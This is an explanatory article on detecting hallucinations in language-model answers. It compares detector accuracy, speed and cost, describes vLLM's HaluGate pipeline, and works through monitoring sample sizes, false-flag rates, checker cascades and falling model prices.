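These studies use different answers and labels, so their scores are hard to compare. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on the same answers from 17 datasets. GPT-4o-mini labelled those answers using reference answers. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B, with AUC averaged over the 17 datasets. Li and colleagues timed the detectors in a separate test on one graphics processor, using up to 100 examples from each of four datasets.

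| Detector | Signal | Extra outputs per answer | Seconds per 100 examples | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | Model states its confidence | 1 | 10.9 | 0.580 |
| Self-evaluation | Model judges its own answer | 1 | 173.9 | 0.672 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0 | 4.5 | 0.664 |
| SAPLMA | Trained probe on activations | 0 | 4.6 | 0.745 |
| MIND | Trained probe on activations | 0 | 84.3 | 0.755 |
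| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | Agreement between samples | 5 | 441.1 | 0.679 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | Agreement between samples | 5 | 444.0 | 0.693 |
| Semantic entropy | Agreement between samples | 5 | 443.8 | 0.621 |

The times include collecting evidence (such as extra answers or activations), training the detector where necessary, and scoring the examples. They seem to leave out generating the original answers, since generating 100 answers takes roughly 85 seconds and perplexity takes only 4.5 seconds. They also leave out labelling the probes' training data. Some of the listed times are misleading because a detector reused stored results. SAR, another sampling method, is listed at 5.1 seconds although it needs five extra answers, so its real time must be close to that of semantic entropy.

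Sampling took almost 100 times as long as perplexity and improved AUC by at most 0.03. The two probes were more accurate than any sampling method, but they used labelled examples from the same datasets, which perplexity and sampling don't need. Access to activations did not guarantee a good result, since CCS, which finds a direction in the activations without labels, scored only 0.567.

Semantic entropy's average AUC conceals a large difference between datasets. Its AUC was 0.791 on TriviaQA, almost the same as in the study by Farquhar and colleagues, but 0.503 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Long solutions can reach the same answer by different steps, which probably makes them hard to group. On news summaries, SelfCheckGPT with the entailment classifier had the highest AUC of any detector for this model, at 0.700, but its AUC for the other three models was between 0.589 and 0.644.

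### Errors that need a capable reader

Signals that take little compute work best on short factual answers where the model is uncertain, because the uncertainty shows in its token probabilities or in answers that change between samples. They are much less useful when the model is confident in a wrong answer. Catching those errors requires outside evidence or a second model that can answer correctly.

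When a source is available, the model that checks text against it doesn't always have to be large. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with decision models, which return one of a fixed set of labels and a probability, without an explanation. The table shows balanced accuracy for three kinds of error.

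| Labelling model | Conflict with the source (RAGTruth) | Contradictions within a text | Broken instructions | Cost of 2,675 RAGTruth checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7 | 77.1 | 78.9 | $10.97 |
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7 | 73.3 | 71.1 | $0.09 |
| GPT-6 Luna, label only | 64.0 | 67.0 | 54.2 | $0.44 |

On RAGTruth, the best proxy system from Singh and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 75.3, though on a different selection of answers. Perplexity Decider matched GPT-6 Sol on RAGTruth at less than a hundredth of the cost, so a cheap model can be good enough at comparing an answer with its source. Luna is also cheap and has access to the source, but it scored low.

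Perplexity Decider and GPT-6 Sol scored equally on RAGTruth but tended to make opposite errors. Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. A different threshold might bring them closer together. GPT-6 Sol was 4 points more accurate on contradictions and 8 points more accurate on broken instructions. To find these errors, a model has to compare distant parts of a text or check a response against each condition in the prompt. Word overlap and the writer's uncertainty are of little help with either.

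## Checking live traffic: HaluGate and the cost of deployment

A detector that does well on a test set may still be too slow or expensive for a live service. The open-source vLLM project, which makes software for running language models, designed a checker called HaluGate for live use and describes it in *Token-Level Truth*. HaluGate compares an answer with data the model got from a tool, such as a database or a search function. It uses three small classifiers that run on an ordinary CPU, and no large labelling model.

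### HaluGate's three classifiers

In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The tool returns the right dates, 1887–1889, and a height of 330 metres, but the model answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

The first classifier, Sentinel, uses only the user's prompt to predict whether the answer needs fact-checking. A request for a poem or for help with code skips the remaining steps. Sentinel has 149 million parameters and was trained on 50,000 prompts from 14 datasets. It takes about 12 milliseconds to run and classified 96.4% of validation prompts correctly.

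If the prompt calls for facts, the Detector reads the tool's data, the question and the answer, and scores each token of the answer. It marks tokens that score above a threshold, normally 0.8, and joins neighbouring ones into phrases, here "1950" and "500 meters". The Explainer, an entailment classifier, then compares each phrase with the tool's data. It labels both phrases as contradictions, a more serious error than its other kind, phrases that the data neither support nor contradict. If the data support a marked phrase, HaluGate removes the mark.

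The developer chooses whether HaluGate then blocks the answer, adds a warning to its text, puts the warning in the response's headers (which software reads but users don't see), or only records the error.

| Step | Median time | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 12 ms | 28 ms |
| Extracting the tool's data | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Detector | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Explainer | 18 ms | 42 ms |
| Total | 76 ms | 162 ms |

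At 100 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes three seconds to write, so the check adds about 3% to 5% to that time. This only holds for fairly short sources, because the Detector takes about 125 ms with 4,000 tokens of source text and 365 ms with 16,000.

The check can also make users wait longer than the times in the table. HaluGate needs the finished answer, and headers are sent before the text. A service that blocks answers or puts warnings in headers therefore has to hold back the whole answer, which it could otherwise start showing almost at once.

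### What HaluGate misses

On its own, the Detector has an F1 of 59% for hallucinated tokens. It misses nearly half of them, and a third of its flags are wrong. The Explainer can remove wrong flags but cannot find hallucinations the Detector missed, so HaluGate can catch little more than half of them. vLLM publishes no accuracy score for the complete system.

Sentinel's 96.4% may not hold on live traffic either. Its fact-seeking examples came from question-answering datasets, and most of the others came from collections of stories and code, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. Real prompts can mix the two, such as a request for a poem about the first moon landing. If Sentinel classifies such a prompt as not fact-seeking, the answer isn't checked. Sentinel also skips coding questions by design, although a model can answer them with functions that don't exist.

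vLLM reports a "72.2% efficiency gain" from skipping non-factual prompts, on traffic where they make up about 35%. But if all prompts take equally long to check, skipping 35% of them saves at most 35% of the work. The gain must depend on some other measure or on differences in length that vLLM does not explain.

When the model called no tool, HaluGate has nothing to compare the answer with, so it marks the answer as unverified. This takes only the 12 ms needed to run Sentinel. If a chatbot mostly answers without calling tools, HaluGate would mark most of its factual answers as unverified.

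### Blocking, flagging, monitoring and testing

Blocking an answer leaves the least time for checking, because the user waits for the verdict. It also makes false positives harmful, since each one removes an answer that may have been correct. Small classifiers are fast enough, but VeriFastScore, which takes 23 seconds per answer, is not. Blocking makes most sense where the service can offer an alternative, such as a transfer to a member of staff.

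When a service flags doubtful words while the answer streams, a flag can appear a sentence late without doing much harm. A false flag distracts the reader but leaves the answer in place. Probes, which read the model's activations, suit this use well. A service without access to those activations could instead run a small checker on each sentence while the model generates the next.

Monitoring can tolerate much more delay. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot hallucinates can check a random sample of yesterday's answers. If 5% of claims are hallucinated, a sample of about 7,300 independent claims estimates that rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. At GPT-5.2's price of nearly 1.3 cents per check, this costs about $93, whether the chatbot wrote ten thousand answers that day or ten million. Claims from the same answer tend to share errors, so a real sample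 should be somewhat larger.

The checker's own mistakes distort the estimate, but a developer who knows its recall and false positive rate can correct for them:

true rate = (share of claims flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For example, if a checker with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate flags 13% of claims, the true hallucination rate is (13% − 10%) / (70% − 10%) = 5%. The correction makes the estimate less precise, so it requires a larger sample.

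*Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, by Biswas and Vernier of Datadog, describes the company's monitoring product. A large model lists every disagreement between the source and the answer, quoting both, and a smaller model puts the list into a fixed format. Datadog decided against asking the chatbot for repeated answers because that often raises costs five to ten times. Customers can choose to see only contradictions, and not claims that the source merely fails to support. With GPT-4o as the labelling model, the product found 83.3% of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth, and 78.8% of its flags were right.

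Offline evaluation, in which a developer tests a model before release, can take hours and covers a fixed number of answers. Checking 1,000 test answers with ten claims each costs about $128 with GPT-5.2, so most developers can afford a strong labelling model for this. vLLM also proposes HaluGate for offline evaluation. Using it to compare two chatbots is risky, since one may appear to hallucinate less only because its errors are harder for the Detector to recognise.

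### A million answers a day

The cost problem is greatest for a service that checks every claim. If it writes a million answers a day with ten claims each, it needs ten million checks a day. The table uses the prices that Si and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2 and FaithLens.

| Checker | Cost per check | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.275 cents | $127,500 | $46.5 million |
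| FaithLens | 0.008 cents | $830 | $304,000 |

At GPT-6 Astra's output price, writing a million answers of 300 tokens would cost $15,000. Checking them with GPT-5.2 would cost 8.5 times as much. FaithLens would add less than 6% to the cost of writing them.

These figures are for one check per claim, with sources about as long as those in the test data. They exclude searches, any model calls needed to split answers into claims, and discounts for batches or large customers. A service whose model answers from memory would also have to pay for searches. At $10 per thousand, one search per claim would cost $100,000 a day, which would make the choice between GPT-5.2 and FaithLens much less important.

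The FaithLens figure also assumes that every graphics processor is busy all day. One processor can make about 230,000 checks a day, so the service needs 44 of them if its traffic is even. If traffic at the busiest hour is twice the average and the service rents enough processors for that hour all day, it needs 88, and the cost rises to about $1,700. That is still about one seventy-fifth of the cost of GPT-5.2.

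### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a checker that needs little compute creates work, because someone or something has to deal with its flags. The best probes achieved roughly 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate on long answers. If 5% of claims are hallucinated, a checker with those rates would catch 35 of the 50 hallucinations in 1,000 claims, but would also flag 95 of the 950 sound claims. Only 35 of its 130 flags, or 27%, would be right.

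The result depends heavily on how common hallucinations are:

| Hallucinated claims | Correct flags per 1,000 claims | False flags per 1,000 claims | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| 5% | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 7% |

As chatbots hallucinate less, a larger share of the same checker's flags will be wrong. At a 5% hallucination rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to 3.7%, with no loss of recall, for half of the flags to be right.

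At ten million claims a day, this checker would raise 1.3 million flags, 950,000 of them false. People could not review them all. The annotators who reviewed disputed labels for Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes per claim, so reviewing the flags would take 87,000 hours of work each day. Blocking every flagged answer would not work either, because it would block about 65% of ten-claim answers that contain no hallucinations, if errors are independent.

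*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that look for false citations, similarly concludes that language models are worth using as checkers where errors are common (for example, when authors check a paper before publication) or where people review the flags afterwards.

### Sending some claims to a stronger model

A cascade runs a cheap checker on every claim and a strong model on only some of them. In the simplest design, the strong model receives the claims that the cheap checker flags, and its verdict is final. The cost and recall are then:

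cost = c₁ + p × c₂

recall = r₁ × r₂

Here c₁ is the cost of checking all the traffic with the cheap checker, c₂ is the cost of checking it all with the strong model, and p is the share of claims the cheap checker passes to the strong model. r₁ is the cheap checker's recall, and r₂ is the share of the hallucinations passed on that the strong model also flags.

If FaithLens passes 5% of claims to GPT-5.2, the daily cost is $833 + 0.05 × $127,500, or about $7,200. This is 94% less than using GPT-5.2 for everything. But the 5% limit is hard to meet when 5% of claims are hallucinated, because FaithLens can then catch them all only if it flags no sound claims. With 70% recall, it could wrongly flag at most 1.6% of sound claims. With the same recall and a 10% false positive rate, it would pass 13% of claims to GPT-5.2, and the daily cost would rise to about $17,400.

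The next table compares several invented settings for the cheap checker, assuming that 5% of claims are hallucinated and that the strong model flags 90% of the hallucinations it receives.

| Cheap checker's recall | Its false positive rate | Claims passed on | Cost per day | Recall of the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.6% | 5% | $7,200 | 63% |
| 70% | 10% | 13% | $17,400 | 63% |
| 90% | 30% | 33% | $42,900 | 81% |
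| No cheap checker | – | 100% | $127,500 | 90% |

The cascade can catch only the hallucinations that its first stage, the cheap checker, passes to the strong model. At 70% recall, the cheap checker misses 150,000 of the 500,000 hallucinated claims in a day's traffic. Replacing the strong model with a perfect one would catch only 35,000 more hallucinations. Raising the cheap checker's recall to 90% would catch 90,000 more, but lowering its threshold to do so would also send more sound claims to the strong model, which increases the cost.

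The strong model does reduce false alarms. If it wrongly flags 10% of the sound claims it receives, independently of the cheap checker's errors, the 950,000 false flags fall to 95,000. About 77% of the remaining flags are correct, compared with 27% for the cheap checker alone.

A first stage can also miss a whole class of errors. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) proposes a screen that scores words against a table of ranks and runs on a CPU. It is roughly 100,000 times faster than methods that sample several answers, though the speeds of those methods are calculated, not measured. Its AUC is about 0.15 lower. The screen is weak on reasoning errors, so a cascade that relies on it would miss many of them, however good its second stage is.

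A cascade can also fail in the opposite way, by passing on too much. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that a cautious system can look reliable "simply by escalating almost everything". Its accuracy therefore means little unless its cost and workload are also reported.

### Errors that a cascade's own records hide

A developer can't measure the missed hallucinations by looking only at claims that reached the strong model. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) showed a similar problem in mathematics in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*. They had a cheap model write solutions and a second model accept or reject them without seeing the correct answers. A stronger model corrected the rejected solutions, and the researchers then retrained the cheap model on those corrections.

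According to the verifier, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong throughout the experiment, but the true share ranged from 14% to 32%, because retraining made the cheap model worse and the verifier accepted many of its mistakes. The experiment used one training run, so the exact figures could change in another, but the gap is large.

A stronger verifier missed far fewer errors but removed much of the saving. On difficult problems, GPT-4.1 accepted about 5% of the wrong solutions, while GPT-4o-mini accepted 42%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all solutions, although only 39% were wrong, so nearly half the problems went to the expensive model.

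A service that uses a cascade can estimate what the cascade misses by having the strong model or people check a small random sample of the claims it accepts. Checking 7,300 such claims with GPT-5.2 would cost about $93, compared with $7,200 for the cascade.

### A cascade with GPT-6 Astra

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested a cascade of two models on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. The cascade accepted the verdict of Jev, a cheap commercial decision model, when Jev was confident. Otherwise it used the verdict of GPT-6 Astra, a strong model instructed to return only a label.

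| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Cost per 1,000 claims | Cost of ten million claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3 | 76.8% | $0.048 | $480 |
| Cascade | 74.1 | 80.8% | $2.92 | $29,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.8 | 85.9% | $8.93 | $89,300 |

The three balanced accuracies are too close to tell apart with 495 claims, but the difference in recall between Jev and Astra is clearer. Astra caught more hallucinations than Jev but also rejected more supported claims. The cascade passed 29.9% of claims on, six times the share used in the $7,200 budget.

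This design also forwards claims that Jev accepted with low confidence, so it can catch some hallucinations that Jev missed, and the formula r₁ × r₂ does not apply. Hallucinations that Jev accepted confidently still went through.

Jev's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones only modestly well, with an AUC of 0.72. Passing about the same share of claims to Astra at random gave a balanced accuracy of 73.4, which the test could not distinguish from the cascade's. Most of the saving compared with Astra therefore came from using Astra less. Perfect selection would have reached 82.9 while passing on only 20.2% of claims, so a better signal for choosing claims would help a lot.

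Do Rosario and Atef also show that a cascade can easily look better than it is if its confidence threshold is chosen on the same claims used for scoring. When they chose it this way, balanced accuracy rose to 75.8 and the cost fell to $1.62. The figures in the table come from thresholds chosen on other claims.

They simulated the cascade from stored verdicts and did not measure delays. Both work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim checking, though they published their predictions and code. In their results, the cascade costs 61 times as much as Jev alone but improves balanced accuracy by less than one point and recall by about four points, which gives a developer little reason to prefer it.

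### Repeated scoring instead of escalation

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) found that a cheap model with better instructions and repeated scoring can beat escalating to a bigger model. They tested judging in general, not hallucination checking, on about 1,750 examples from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judge models. In each example, the judge rates four responses from 1 to 10 and has to give the best one the highest score.

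One technique adds a sentence of criteria to the judge's instructions. For factual questions, the criteria are whether the response is correct and free of unsupported statements. Another technique averages eight scores per response. Escalation uses the variation in a small model's scores to decide when to consult the larger model. Costs in the table are relative to a single GPT-5.4 score per response.

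| Method | Accuracy, all examples | Accuracy, factuality examples | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7 | 76.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one score with criteria | 74.7 | 77.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores with criteria | 83.6 | 89.1 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores | 79.2 | 83.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores with criteria | 81.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight scores with criteria | 85.8 | 86.1 | 1.3 |
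| GPT-5.4 mini, escalating to GPT-5.4 | 74.9 | – | 1.6 |

Eight scores cost less than eight separate calls because OpenAI charges for the input only once. Most of the benefit came from the first three scores. Escalation did poorly because variation in the small model's scores barely predicted its mistakes, with an AUC of 0.60. A more expensive version that blended both models' scores reached 80.2 at 6.1 times the baseline cost.

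These gains may be smaller for hallucination checks. Lail and Markham count a tie for the highest score as an error, and GPT-5.4 produced ties in 20.4% of examples with one score but only 4.5% with eight. Much of the improvement may therefore come from breaking ties, and ties cannot occur when a checker labels one claim as supported or unsupported. Choosing the best of four responses also disadvantages escalation, because a better score for one response often doesn't change which response wins.

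The examples were short, averaging about 576 tokens, and the models had reasoning turned off. Repeated scoring, like voting, does not correct errors that a model makes consistently. The criteria are easier to adopt than repeated scoring because they add almost nothing to the cost.

### Will falling prices solve the problem?

A checker that is too expensive today may soon be affordable. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a set of advanced science questions. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

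At that rate, the $127,500 daily bill for checking everything with GPT-5.2 would fall to about $9,800 after one year and $750 after two, which is less than FaithLens costs now. The first drop is plausible, because DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning could already do the same work for $10,000 a day with slightly lower accuracy. The second is less certain, because Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, and that the decline slows to about 4.7-fold per year after two years.

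The estimate may not apply to hallucination checking. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind it, uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. A model that does well on those can still be a poor labeller. GPT-6 Luna, for example, is very cheap but did badly on RAGTruth.

Customers' bills have also fallen much less than the price of reaching a fixed score. In *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), prices adjusted for model quality fell by about half per year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. A developer who always uses the newest reasoning model as a labeller may therefore save little.

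Longer outputs have a similar effect. If a service moves from ten-claim answers to research reports with 100 claims, it needs ten times as many checks, which cancels most of a 13-fold price cut. Cheaper tokens also reduce the cost of writing the answers, so checking can remain expensive relative to writing even as both get cheaper.

Delay depends on more than price. In *HALLMARK*, checking one citation with a single call to Mistral Large took a median of 3.3 seconds, and one check in ten took more than 4.2 seconds. A checker that reads one set of search results before writing the next query has to wait at each step.

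Claims may become harder to check as chatbots improve. Rajput and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check solutions to school mathematics problems from models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion, probably because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing. If factual claims follow the same pattern, a service that upgrades its chatbot but not its checker will catch a smaller share of the errors, even as the cost of each check falls.
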